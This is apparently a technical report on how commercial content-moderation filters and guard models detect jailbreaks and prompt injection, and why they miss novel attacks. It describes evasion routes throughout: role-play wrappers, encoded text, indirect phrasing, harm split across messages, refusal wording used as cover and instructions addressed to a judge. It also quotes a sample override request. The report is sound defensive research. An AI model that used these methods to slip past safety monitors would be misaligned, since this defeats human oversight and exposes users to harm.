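# Robustness of commercial content moderation classifiers to novel jailbreak attacks

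## Moderation services, jailbreaks and the measures used to judge a filter

A moderation service is a filter, sold or hosted by a vendor, that labels text or images as harmful, as an attack, or as acceptable. Companies that build chatbots and other products on a large language model put such a filter around the model to spare users harmful replies and to stop users who try to misuse the product. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all offer one. The model's developer also trains the model itself to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that someone writes to make a model give help that its rules forbid. People keep inventing new jailbreaks, but a vendor can train a filter only on attacks it has seen or thought of, so filters tend to do worst on the newest ones. It is hard to say how much worse they do, and for how long, because vendors use the same words for different things and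 some of the usual figures are easy to misread.

### The path of a request

Suppose a customer types a question into a shop's chat assistant. The application first sends the text to an input filter. If the filter raises no flag, the text goes on to the model, the model writes a reply, an output filter checks the reply, and the customer sees it. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes its own service in this order. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the whole path as

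Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

The expression is evaluated from the inside out. P is the user's prompt. The inner Filter passes P on unchanged if it classifies P as safe, and otherwise returns a stop symbol or a fixed refusal. LLM is the language model, which turns the prompt into a reply. The outer Filter then does the same with the reply as the inner one did with the prompt. Google advises customers to configure the two filters separately because prompts and replies carry different risks.

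A jailbreak therefore has to get past both the filters and the model's own training. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack as successful only if the filter allows the exchange and the model still produces harmful content.

Checking the reply as well as the prompt helps because an attacker can disguise a request as noise, while the answer is usually in plain language. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives this as a reason for screening replies. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, compared filters on the prompt, on the reply and on both. Filtering only the reply left users with the most useful answers, probably because the model safely handled many prompts that an input filter would have blocked, but filtering both exposed users to fewer harmful replies. A check on the reply comes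 too late if an agent, a model that acts through software tools, has already sent an email or deleted a file. Microsoft offers checks for agents at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output.

The formula leaves out what happens after a flag. OpenAI's built-in moderation lets the model generate its reply even when it flags something. The application receives the scores and determines how to use them. Google has a mode that only logs detections. A service can therefore detect an attack while the user still gets the answer, so readers of a test result need to know whether the tester counted flags or blocked replies.

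### Three questions that products merge

A filter may be designed to detect harmful content, a user's attack on the model, or instructions for the model hidden in outside material, such as a web page or an email.

A message can be a prompt attack without requesting harmful content. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a banking application customer who tells the assistant to disregard its earlier instructions, become a chef and explain how to bake a pizza. The recipe is harmless, but AWS reasonably classes the message as a prompt attack because the customer is trying to override the bank's instructions.

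| Case | Harmful content? | User attacking the model? | Hidden instructions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request for help with a crime | Yes | No | No |
| Pizza request to the banking assistant | No | Yes | No |
| The criminal request inside a jailbreak | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web page with concealed text that tells an assistant to praise a product | No | No | Yes |

OpenAI's moderation service addresses only the first question. It has 13 categories, from harassment to graphic violence, and none for attacks. It should not flag the pizza message, whereas AWS's attack filter should. A test that compares the share of the same "jailbreaks" flagged by each service therefore partly measures differences in what they are designed to detect. Microsoft's Prompt Shields separates attacks by the user from instructions hidden in documents, but Microsoft's examples of user attacks include a bare request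 to converse in an encoded format, with nothing harmful in it. Google separates its harm categories from attacks but uses a single filter for jailbreaks and prompt injection.

The term "prompt injection" is also used inconsistently. AWS applies it to a user overriding the developer's instructions. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a survey of such attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target (the model's safety training) and an injection by its mechanism (text that overrides the instructions of an application or a user). The pizza message would therefore be an injection under that definition too. For someone who runs a filter, it is more useful to limit the term to instructions hidden in material that the model reads. The user is often the victim of such an attack, in which case suspending their account would be the wrong response.

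### What makes an attack new

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) splits a malicious prompt into an exploit and a payload. The exploit is the reusable wrapping, such as a role-play scenario in which the usual rules supposedly don't apply, and the payload is the harmful request inside it. An exploit that works with any payload is "universal", so one person can publish it and thousands can use it with their own requests. A single-use jailbreak works with only one payload. The split doesn't suit some attacks, such as a long conversation that gradually moves towards a forbidden subject, because there is no separate wrapping to reuse.

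An attack is novel if the training data for the filter version being tested contained no attacks of that type. The same attack can therefore be novel for one version or service but not for another. Vendors describe their training data only in general terms, so outsiders usually have to guess from dates whether an attack is novel.

An attack can be new in its exploit or in its payload. A new exploit disguises a familiar harmful request, so the filter misses what it would flag in plain words. A new payload is a harm that the filter's categories or training examples never covered, and the attacker may need no exploit to request it, only a polite question. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (September 2024) announced a model with harm categories that the previous version lacked. Training the previous version on disguised prompts would not have added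 those categories.

To repair a filter against a new wrapping, the vendor needs examples of it, but for a new harm, somebody must first decide which content counts as harmful. Piet and colleagues assume that a prompt's correct label never changes, which is fair for the universal jailbreaks they study but fails as soon as a vendor changes its policy.

Filters can also miss old attacks. Google states that Model Armor does not decode encoded text and that it evaluates each prompt and reply without the rest of the conversation, so an attack that exploits either limit could get through.

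### Update lag, and why the filter can move faster than the model

Update lag is the time from an attack's first publication or use until the deployed filter reliably detects new variants of it. A vendor can block the exact published text within hours, but the filter may still miss a reworded version. Detection should therefore be tested on a held-out variant, which is a new example of the known attack type that the vendor did not use for the update. A release note announcing a fix does not end the lag, nor does a fix that has not yet reached the customer's region or product tier.

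Piet and colleagues observe that the safety training of deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. Retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, and it risks harming everything else the model does, so the developer has to test far more than its refusals. A separate filter can in principle keep this lag short because it has one narrow task. The vendor can retrain it on recent attacks, check its errors and deploy it without changing the model's weights. Piet and colleagues retrained their own detector every week. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) adds that prompt checks do not depend on which model they protect, so one update can serve many products.

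Vendors seem to differ in how often they update their filters, which are supposed to be easier to change than the models. Microsoft says that it regularly adds defences to Prompt Shields as new attack types come to light. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still documented the September 2024 version, with evaluations on the datasets available at that time. That filter builds on GPT-4o and has not changed, although the code samples in OpenAI's moderation guide now pair the service with GPT-6.2 Astra.

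### Thresholds and error rates

Most filters score each text and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the threshold in a standard way. They run the detector on harmless prompts, choose a tolerable false alarm rate, and set the threshold so that only that share of the prompts scores above it. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a tolerance of 1%, the ten highest-scoring prompts are flagged.

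Several rates describe the result:

- The detection rate is the share of harmful or attacking items that the filter flags. The miss rate is the share it lets through, and the two sum to one.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful or attacks.
- The pass rate belongs to the whole path: the share of harmful attempts that the filters flag neither at the input nor at the output.

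Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent prompts. Vendors rarely express this trade-off as a number, and their settings measure different things. Google's levels indicate confidence that a violation is present, while Microsoft's levels for harmful content indicate severity. A mild but unmistakable insult therefore ranks high on Google's scale and low on Microsoft's. Microsoft's table also labels the Low setting "Least restrictive", although by Microsoft's description that setting flags the most content.

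The pass rate cannot be calculated by multiplying the miss rates for prompts and replies, because a filter that misses a prompt is often more likely to miss the reply as well. For one attack on the model Mistral-7B, Xin and colleagues found that OpenAI's filter flagged 49% of prompts and 47% of replies. If the errors had been independent, 27% of attempts would have passed, but 37% did. The study's formula labels these misses "FP", which usually stands for false positives. A pass does not mean that the attack worked, since the unflagged reply may be a refusal. A second filter also adds another chance that a harmless exchange will be wrongly blocked.

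### Why rare attacks make precision low

A hypothetical service receives one million prompts a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are attacks and 999,000 are harmless. Its filter detects 95% of the attacks.

| | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Attacks missed | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | 950 / 10,940, about 9% | 950 / 1,949, about 49% |

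At a 1% false-positive rate, which sounds strict, the filter stops more than ten harmless prompts for every attack. In general, with π for the share of prompts that are attacks, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate,

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When attacks are rare, precision depends mostly on how the false-positive rate f compares with the share of interactions that are attacks, π. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a parallel example for defences against deception. If 1% of interactions are attacks, a defence with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 47.6%. If attacks are ten times rarer, the false-positive rate must fall to 0.1% to keep precision about the same.

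The two rates in the invented example are realistic. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%. One research detector rejected three, and another rejected only one, or 0.06%. With so few rejections, the true rate could be several times higher.

The example is also generous because it holds detection at 95% while false positives fall tenfold. Real filters catch fewer attacks when they are set to produce fewer false positives. One detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested on Llama-3 caught on average 68% of attacks with its threshold set for 5% false positives, and 42% with it set for 1%. If the stricter filter in the table caught only half the attacks, its precision would be 33%, still far better than the looser filter's 9%, but it would miss 500 attacks a day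 instead of 50.

A published precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test prompts were harmful. Xin and colleagues report 94% precision for Llama Guard, with 96% detection and 6% false positives, on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. At the same detection and false positive rates, precision would fall below 2% in traffic where 0.1% of prompts are harmful. This underestimates Llama Guard's precision in ordinary use, because the harmless test prompts were deliberately similar to the harmful ones, and ordinary customers' prompts are easier to classify.

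Testing on curated prompts can overstate a filter's accuracy just as badly. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false positives on a curated collection of instructions, then ran one of their detectors on prompts from real chatbot users. It flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on the language model it was attached to. If the false positive rate of the 1% filter in the table tripled in the same way, the filter would flag about 30,000 harmless prompts a day, and its precision would be 3%.

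## How commercial services detect harmful content and attacks

Commercial filters classify text in four main ways. Some use classifiers that score a text separately for each category of harm. Others use guard models, which are language models trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe. A third group uses general-purpose models to check the text against a written policy. The simplest filters compare the text with a list of forbidden words or patterns. Vendors often combine these designs. The design determines what someone must supply before the filter can recognise a new attack, and who can supply it. Usually only the vendor can retrain a classifier, but any customer can add a line to a blocklist.

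Suppose a user asks the shop's chat assistant how to shoplift and puts the request inside a new kind of role-play scenario.

### Classifiers with a score for each harm

A classifier first splits the message into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a neural network turns them into a list of numbers, h, that represents the whole message. In the simplest version, the classifier has learned a set of weights w and an offset b for each harm category c, and computes

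score_c = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_c · h + b_c)))

Training adjusts the weights so that w_c · h is high for messages that people labelled as in the category and low for the rest. The formula maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. The filter flags the message if any score exceeds the threshold for its category. If the role-play makes h resemble the harmless fiction in the training data more than it resembles requests for criminal advice, the score for crime stays low and the message passes.

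OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, includes a sample result in which a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. The scores add up to more than 1 because one item can belong to several categories. The guide doesn't give the thresholds, but the service flags the frame for violence and not for graphic violence, so the threshold for graphic violence must be above 0.38.

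Microsoft also uses neural classifiers, but they return a severity level instead of a probability. Text gets a level from 0 to 7 in each harm category, and images get 0, 2, 4 or 6.

To train a classifier to detect a new role-play attack, the vendor needs many labelled role-play prompts that contain a harmful request and many that don't. Without the harmless examples, the classifier may start to flag every story. Detecting a new category of harm also requires a new classifier output with its own weights. Customers of a hosted service can rarely do any of this themselves. Microsoft is a partial exception. *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists a preview feature that lets customers train a category on their own examples, but it works only in English and on texts of up to 1,000 characters, which is shorter than many jailbreaks.

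### Guard models and generalist judges

A guard model writes its verdict as text. The developer puts the message into a fixed template, usually with a list of harm categories, and the model computes a number called a logit for every token that could come next. Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, begins its answer with "safe" or "unsafe" and then names the category. The developer can turn the logits z of those two words into a score:

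p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

With logits of 2 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the score is 0.73. A threshold of 0.5 gives the same result as choosing the more likely word, and a developer who wants a stricter filter can lower it. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trained language models to predict whether a filter's decision was correct, and used the same kind of calculation to get probabilities from them.

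The first token a guard model generates determines its verdict, and the category that follows may help a human reviewer but cannot change the result. This makes guard models fast, but it also means they must detect disguised harmful content without first writing out any reasoning. Some newer guard models do reason first, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which also accepts a developer-written policy.

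Like a classifier, a guard model usually needs labelled data to learn a new attack. If the template contains the category definitions, the developer can edit them and may get some coverage of a new type of harm immediately. Editing the definitions helps much less against harmful content that is disguised in a new way, because how the model interprets the wording still depends partly on the old examples it was trained on.

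A generalist judge is a model that has not been specially trained for moderation. It receives a policy, the text to judge and instructions on how to answer, and a program extracts the verdict from its response. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters, using the same prompt for all the generalist judges and each guard model's own input format. The specialised filters ran about five times as fast as the judges on ordinary harmful content.

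Judges don't always provide a score. The GPT-5.4 interface that Faulkner and colleagues used for their evaluators did not return token probabilities for the verdicts, so each verdict was only a yes or no. Without a score, a developer who wants fewer false alarms can't adjust a threshold and has to rewrite the policy and test it again.

On the other hand, the developer can respond to a new attack by changing the policy text, perhaps within the hour. For the role-play example, it might be enough to add a sentence telling the judge to assess what the reply would enable, whatever the fictional frame. A policy change like this won't be enough if the judge can't decode the disguise. The policy can tell the judge to flag anything it can't decode, but the judge will then flag some harmless text too. The judge's prompt also includes the attacker's text, so an attacker can address instructions to the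 judge as well as to the model behind it.

### Rules and blocklists

A blocklist flags text that matches a listed word, phrase or pattern. Microsoft supplies a built-in list of profanities, and customers can upload their own lists. To cover a new attack, someone adds a rule. This works well against a universal exploit that many people copy word for word, but badly once they reword it. Broad rules also block harmless text. For example, a rule against the phrase "pretend to be" would stop the shoplifter in our example, but also many parents writing bedtime stories.

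Rules can also use statistics. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is and rejects the most improbable texts. The guardrail survey *SoK* notes that this works only against attacks with unreadable strings of characters attached. The role-play scenario would pass because it is ordinary prose.

### How OpenAI built its classifier

OpenAI launched its moderation service in 2022, and Markov and colleagues described the method in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2023). One difficulty was that harmful messages are rare. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, annotators who label 10,000 random messages will find only about ten harmful ones to cover every category.

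Active learning makes better use of annotators' time. The current classifier scores a large pool of real messages, and the developers select the ones it could learn most from, chiefly those that scored close to the threshold or looked likely to be harmful. Annotators label these messages, the developers retrain the classifier, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI describes a similar loop for its current model, combining de-identified real-world data, expert labels and synthetic examples.

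The synthetic examples can target a known weakness. An early version of the classifier tended to treat any mention of certain demographic groups as hateful. The developers wrote template insults and filled in the subject with either a group, labeled hateful, or a random object such as a black blanket, labeled safe. With 69,000 such examples, the average AUPRC on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against detection rate, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

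Active learning helps less with novel attacks. If the classifier gives a well-disguised request a score near zero, the request looks neither uncertain nor harmful, so the developers don't select it for labeling. Markov and colleagues also selected some messages at random, but a random sample seldom includes a rare attack. The vendor then has to learn of the attack another way, such as from a customer or a published paper.

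OpenAI replaced its earlier text-only classifiers with omni-moderation, its current model, which also accepts images. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the last of the old models shut down on 27 October 2025, after six months' notice. On an internal test in 40 languages, the new model improved on its predecessor by 42%.

For the current model, OpenAI reports AUPRC values from 0.950 for sexual content down to 0.637 for threatening harassment, with 0.747 for advice on crime. AUPRC tends to be lower for categories with few positive examples in the test, so these values are not a simple ranking of how well the model detects each category. The outside datasets that OpenAI names consist of tweets, forum posts and online comments, so a good result on them is weak evidence that the model would detect a harmful request inside a jailbreak.

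### What the services cover

Microsoft has renamed its moderation service, Azure AI Content Safety, to Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane. A separate Microsoft guide, *Prompt Shields*, covers the service's attack detector. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced the two tiers of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails.

| | OpenAI moderation endpoint | Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety | AWS Bedrock Guardrails |
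| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm categories | 13, including advice on crime | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct |
| Attack detection | None | Prompt Shields, with separate checks for user attacks and hidden instructions | A prompt-attack filter |
| Where it checks | Any text or image; or prompt and reply in one call | Prompts and replies; also tool calls and tool responses for agents (preview) | Prompts and replies, with separate settings |
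| Result | A flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each category | A severity for each harm; true or false for attacks | A confidence level from none to high |
| Languages | Tested in 40 | Eight tested for most features | Up to 60 in the Standard tier |
| Customer's controls | Own thresholds on the scores | Severity thresholds, blocklists, custom categories | Filter strength, denied topics, block or detect only |
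| Choice of version | One dated model | Dated API versions | Classic or Standard tier |

A plain request for help with shoplifting falls under OpenAI's "illicit" category, which OpenAI illustrates with shoplifting, and Amazon's "misconduct" category, but it fits none of Microsoft's four. By Microsoft's definitions, its harm filter should let the plain request through, and only Prompt Shields could be expected to stop the role-play version. A company that relies on Azure to block help with theft or fraud needs a custom category or another filter.

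Coverage of images is narrower than coverage of text. OpenAI's service checks images for only six of its 13 categories, all of which concern violence, self-harm or sexual content. A near-zero harassment score on a picture of a threatening letter therefore doesn't mean that the letter is harmless. The result includes a field listing which kinds of input each score applies to, and an application should check it before relying on a low score.

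Microsoft's Prompt Shields recognises four classes of user attack: attempts to change the system's rules, fake conversations inside a single message, role-play, and encoded text. This list is unusually specific and gives testers a starting point. The role-play class includes giving the model human emotions or opinions, so companion chatbots are likely to trigger false alarms. None of the four classes covers a conversation that moves towards a forbidden subject over many messages.

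Microsoft's Prompt Shields also includes an option called Spotlighting, which is off by default. It encodes outside documents before the model receives them, so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than the user's own words. Spotlighting does not flag attacks, so a test that counts flags would miss any benefit from it.

Amazon's Standard tier distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injection internally, and AWS promises in *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* that it protects against prompt attacks better than the Classic tier. Customers must opt in and allow AWS to process requests in other regions, which may rule the tier out for companies that have to keep data in one country. AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025) that it had extended the filters to harmful text in comments, variable names and other parts of computer code.

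The total number of languages a service supports can overstate how well it covers them. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* separates languages for which AWS tuned the models from those in which it only tested them, and warns that guardrails are "ineffective" in all others. The Classic tier covers English, French and Spanish, according to AWS's *GuardrailTopicsTier*, a reference page for the denied-topics feature. Microsoft expects its filters to work in many untested languages, but with varying quality. Both companies advise customers to test the languages their own users write in.

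Google Model Armor has a single filter for jailbreaks and prompt injection, and harm filters for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content. Lakera Guard, made by a security company, concentrates on attacks but also checks for harmful content, personal data and suspicious links. The company runs a public game, Gandalf, in which players try to trick a language model into revealing a password. The game gives Lakera a steady supply of attacks that people have invented, which should help Lakera Guard detect attacks with new wording. But players trying to get a password may use different methods from people who want help with a crime.

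### Agents and tools

Moderation leaves more gaps in agents than in chatbots. When a developer requests moderation scores along with a generated reply, OpenAI's service checks the data the model sends to a tool and the results that come back, but not the tool's name or description. A company that connects its agent to other people's tools should treat those descriptions as unfiltered outside text.

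In Microsoft's system, the risk comes from configuration, because an agent's guardrail completely replaces the guardrail on the underlying model. Microsoft gives the example of a customer who checks for violence in the agent's input and output but not in its tool calls or tool responses. Those steps then get no violence check, even if the model's own guardrail includes one. Companies also can't test a new control on an agent by recording detections without blocking, as they can on a model.

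Microsoft reports that its filters perform better when they can distinguish the developer's instructions, the user's words and the assistant's replies. An application that pastes all three into one block of text may get worse results than Microsoft got in its own tests.

### Long texts, conversations and streamed replies

Azure's text filter accepts up to 10,000 characters at a time. Prompt Shields accepts a prompt of the same length plus up to five documents, which share a further 10,000 characters. Applications have to split anything longer. InfoQ (2026) describes how Microsoft's API gateway, which sits between applications and models, does this with windows that overlap by an adjustable amount. For a text of n characters, a window of L characters and an overlap of v, the number of windows is

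(n − v) / (L − v), rounded up

A 25,000-character document with an overlap of 1,000 characters needs three windows. The overlap ensures that any passage of up to 1,000 characters appears whole in at least one window. A longer attack may be split between windows, in which case the filter has to recognise it from a part. Each extra window also adds a chance of a false positive. If each window had a false-positive rate of 1% and the errors were independent, a harmless document in three windows would have about a 3% chance of being flagged.

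Conversations pose the same difficulty. *SoK* separates filters that check a single prompt or reply from those that consider the whole session. Model Armor is in the first group. OpenAI's and Microsoft's guides don't explain whether earlier messages affect the verdict on the latest one. A developer can join the last few messages and submit them together, but the joined text soon reaches Azure's limit, and one flagged message can cause everything after it to be flagged.

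Output filters are less effective when an application streams the reply, showing it to the user while the model is still writing. OpenAI returns its scores only after the model has finished, so the user has already read whatever the filter flags. Microsoft's gateway holds back a sliding window of text, checks it, and stops sending if it finds a violation. InfoQ warns that the gateway returns no error when it stops, so an application may mistake a blocked reply for a dropped connection.

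### Settings and versions

The same setting can have opposite effects in different vendors' services. Azure's "low" threshold is its strictest, whereas Bedrock's "high" filter strength blocks the most, because it acts even on detections in which the classifier has low confidence. Copying "high" from Bedrock to Azure would therefore turn a strict filter into a lenient one. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* also describes an option to report detections without blocking anything.

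A "version" of OpenAI's *omni-moderation* model can mean either a dated snapshot or the "latest" label. The model's page lists one snapshot, which customers can select by name to keep the model's behaviour the same. The "latest" label currently leads to that snapshot but will move when OpenAI releases another. OpenAI promised in 2024 that scores would be more consistent across future models, but still warns in its guide that custom thresholds may need recalibration.

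Microsoft assigns dated versions to its API, the format in which applications send requests and receive results. When Microsoft releases a new stable version, it deprecates the previous one after 90 days if the two are compatible. Customers can't infer from an unchanged API version that the classifier behind it is also unchanged. Amazon's customers choose between tiers and can save numbered versions of their own settings, which is not the same as freezing Amazon's model.

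Buyers need to know whether a service's model is frozen or changes without notice. Test results are easier to repeat with a frozen model, but it keeps every weakness it had at release. A model that changes without notice may detect more new attacks next month and also block more ordinary customers.

### Filters that laboratories run around their own models

AI laboratories also build filters that outsiders can't buy separately. The best-known are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025. They are based on a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language for which kinds of content to block and which to allow. The rules on allowed content matter because a filter against chemical weapons, for instance, should still let through a student's chemistry homework.

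A language model uses the rules to write many synthetic prompts and replies, both harmful and harmless. Anthropic varies them with translations, changes of style and known jailbreak techniques, then trains classifiers on the results. An input classifier checks what the user sends, and an output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it. The output classifier can stop a reply partway, which avoids the streaming problem that OpenAI's customers face.

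A generalist judge is given its policy with each message, whereas Anthropic's classifiers learn theirs only from training data. To change the rules, the company has to generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. This is slower than editing a judge's prompt, but much faster than collecting and labelling thousands of real messages. Once somebody notices the new role-play attack, Anthropic could add the technique to its set of variations and apply it to every harmful request in the collection. Synthetic data can provide many more examples of known disguises, but it won't reliably include one that is new to both the developers and the generating model.

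Waibl and colleagues left these Anthropic classifiers out of their comparison because developers can't install them in other systems. A company that builds on Claude may get some protection from them, but can't set their thresholds or use them to check another model's replies. Anthropic also designed them mainly to prevent help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, so a shop still needs its own filter to keep its assistant from insulting customers or advising thieves.

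### What a buyer should be able to answer

A company can't fill every gap in a filter's documentation by watching the filter work. Faulkner and colleagues point out that commercial filters often return only a decision, and that privacy rules may forbid staff to read the messages being judged. The company then knows how many messages the filter blocked but not how many of those decisions were right. It should settle as many of the following questions as possible before signing a contract.

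| Question | Answered? | What the vendors publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which harms does the filter cover, and does it detect attacks as well? | Yes | Lists of categories; Microsoft also lists classes of attack |
| Which languages did the vendor tune for, and which did it only test? | Partly | AWS separates the two; Microsoft lists eight languages in which it trained and tested most models |
| How long a text can the filter check at once? | Partly | Microsoft gives limits for each feature; OpenAI's guide gives none for text |
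| Do earlier messages affect the verdict? | Partly | Google's filter ignores them; **unanswered** in OpenAI's and Microsoft's guides |
| What happens if the check fails? | Partly | OpenAI returns an error in place of the scores, and the application must decide whether to show the reply |
| Can the customer keep the same classifier, or learn when it changes? | Partly | OpenAI offers a dated model; **unanswered** for the classifiers behind Microsoft's API versions |
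| Which types of attack did the training data contain, and up to what date? | No | **Unanswered** beyond general descriptions |
| At each setting, what share of new attacks and of harmless messages does the filter flag? | No | **Unanswered** in OpenAI's and Microsoft's guides |

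## Why filters miss new attacks and how quickly they go out of date

Vendors don't disclose which attacks they train their filters on, but research on openly available detectors gives a fair idea of what a filter will miss. The training data may contain nothing like the attack. The filter may react to wording instead of intent, or fail to decode text that the model can decode. It may check one message at a time when the harm is spread over several, or have no category for the harm. These failures look different in test results and need different repairs.

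### Training on past attacks

A classifier's training data contains no attacks invented after the vendor finished collecting it. The usual test doesn't measure how well the classifier handles such attacks. The developer shuffles all the examples, trains on nine tenths of them and tests on the rest, so every type of attack in the test also appears in training.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) reports this test and a stricter one on the same small classifier. The data were 5,441 synthetic prompts, about half of them attempts to override an application's instructions. On the shuffled data, the classifier got every test prompt right. Akhi then kept three attack types out of training: encoded text, instructions split into pieces for the model to reassemble, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%. The classifier still caught every attack of the two main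 injection types it had trained on, but in a repeat run it caught only 18.2% of the encoded ones. Testers should look for near-perfect detection of most types alongside a collapse on one or two, because an average over all attacks can hide it.

Adding only 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to the training data raised the score on the relevant part of the test from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither a larger training set nor a larger model made a comparable difference, so the classifier had lacked the right examples rather than capacity. A vendor should expect a smaller gain from its first two dozen examples of a real attack, because Akhi's 24 came from the same synthetic collection as the test prompts, and real variants differ more.

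*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found a similar gap in 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts. The classifiers use a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt. Fomin trained them on 17 datasets, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset. He measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt (0.5 is guessing). With Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 on shuffled data and 0.912 on datasets the classifier hadn't seen. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

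Results varied widely around the average. On one collection of attacks against agents, the classifier built on Llama detected 98.9%, and the one built on a small Qwen model detected none. Both had scored above 0.99 on shuffled data, so that score did not predict the difference.

### Reliance on surface features

Training rewards any feature that separates the attacks from the harmless examples, and wording is easier to learn than intent. In Fomin's collection, six datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts. A classifier that recognised a dataset's formatting could therefore label prompts from those eleven correctly. Fomin trained a second classifier only to identify a prompt's dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

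Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, isolated the effect of wording by preparing indirect, direct and blunt versions of each of 647 harmful requests. Language models and human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. Karne set each guard model's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chatbot prompts, then counted how many of the harmful requests the model flagged.

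| Guard model | Indirect wording | Direct wording | Blunt wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

Karne also changed Qwen3Guard's activations without changing the text, using a set of indirect requests that the protected model had answered. Shifting the activations by the average difference between blunt and indirect wording raised the share of requests flagged from 26% to 100%. A shift calculated only from harmless requests raised it to 96%, so Qwen3Guard seems to treat bluntness itself as evidence of harm. Karne ran this experiment only on Qwen3Guard, but the table suggests that the other guards have the same weakness to some degree.

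The protected model, Gemma 4, was also more vulnerable to indirect requests. It answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were phrased bluntly and 340 when they were phrased indirectly, so the guards missed the most requests in the phrasing the model was most likely to answer.

Filters that check replies also rely on shortcuts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that many guard models treat typical refusal wording as a sign that the whole reply is safe, and that smaller models tend to do this more. A harmful reply that includes such wording can therefore pass.

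A generalist judge may depend less on surface form. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared a prompted general model, Qwen2.5-7B, with two specialised injection detectors on an unusual type of hidden instruction. The judge's AUC was 0.91, while the detectors scored 0.62 and 0.42, the latter worse than guessing. The study then added a sentence to each attack telling the classifier that the content was safe. The detectors caught 108 and 104 more attacks, because the added sentence itself looked like an injection.

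A tester can check whether a filter relies on surface features by rewording a request without changing its meaning. If the verdict changes, the filter is responding to style.

### Text that the model can decode and the filter cannot

Filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, since they have to run on every message. A large model may follow instructions written in an encoding or a rare language that a small filter can't reliably interpret. This gap can widen when the company replaces the model with a more capable one but keeps the same filter.

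A filter's input format can limit what it can check. Fomin points out that Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, another of Meta's detectors, accept only conversation text and cannot represent the descriptions of an agent's tools, so Fomin couldn't test them on attacks against agents. Prompt Guard also takes no more than 512 tokens at once, so Piet and colleagues had to split longer jailbreaks into segments and use the highest segment score.

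Filters also have a theoretical limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, 2025) proves that, for some language models, an attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. Ball concludes that external filters can't make a model safe. However, the proof is a theoretical result about certain models and doesn't estimate how often real filters miss real attacks. Most of the misses described here have more ordinary causes.

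In this kind of failure, the misses cluster by the form of the request, so the filter flags a request in plain English but misses the same request when it is encoded. Good results on encoded attacks can also overstate how well a filter tells harmful prompts from harmless ones. ProtectAI's injection detector caught all 300 of Akhi's encoded attacks, but Akhi's dataset contains no harmless encoded prompts, so a detector that flagged every encoded text would have scored the same.

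### Harm spread over several messages

An attacker can split a harmful goal into pieces that would each pass a filter. A filter that checks each message separately will find nothing harmful, and training it on more single messages won't help. Llama Guard 3 works this way as released. *TRACE* (2026) adapted it by supplying the whole conversation and an instruction to consider what the requests were building towards.

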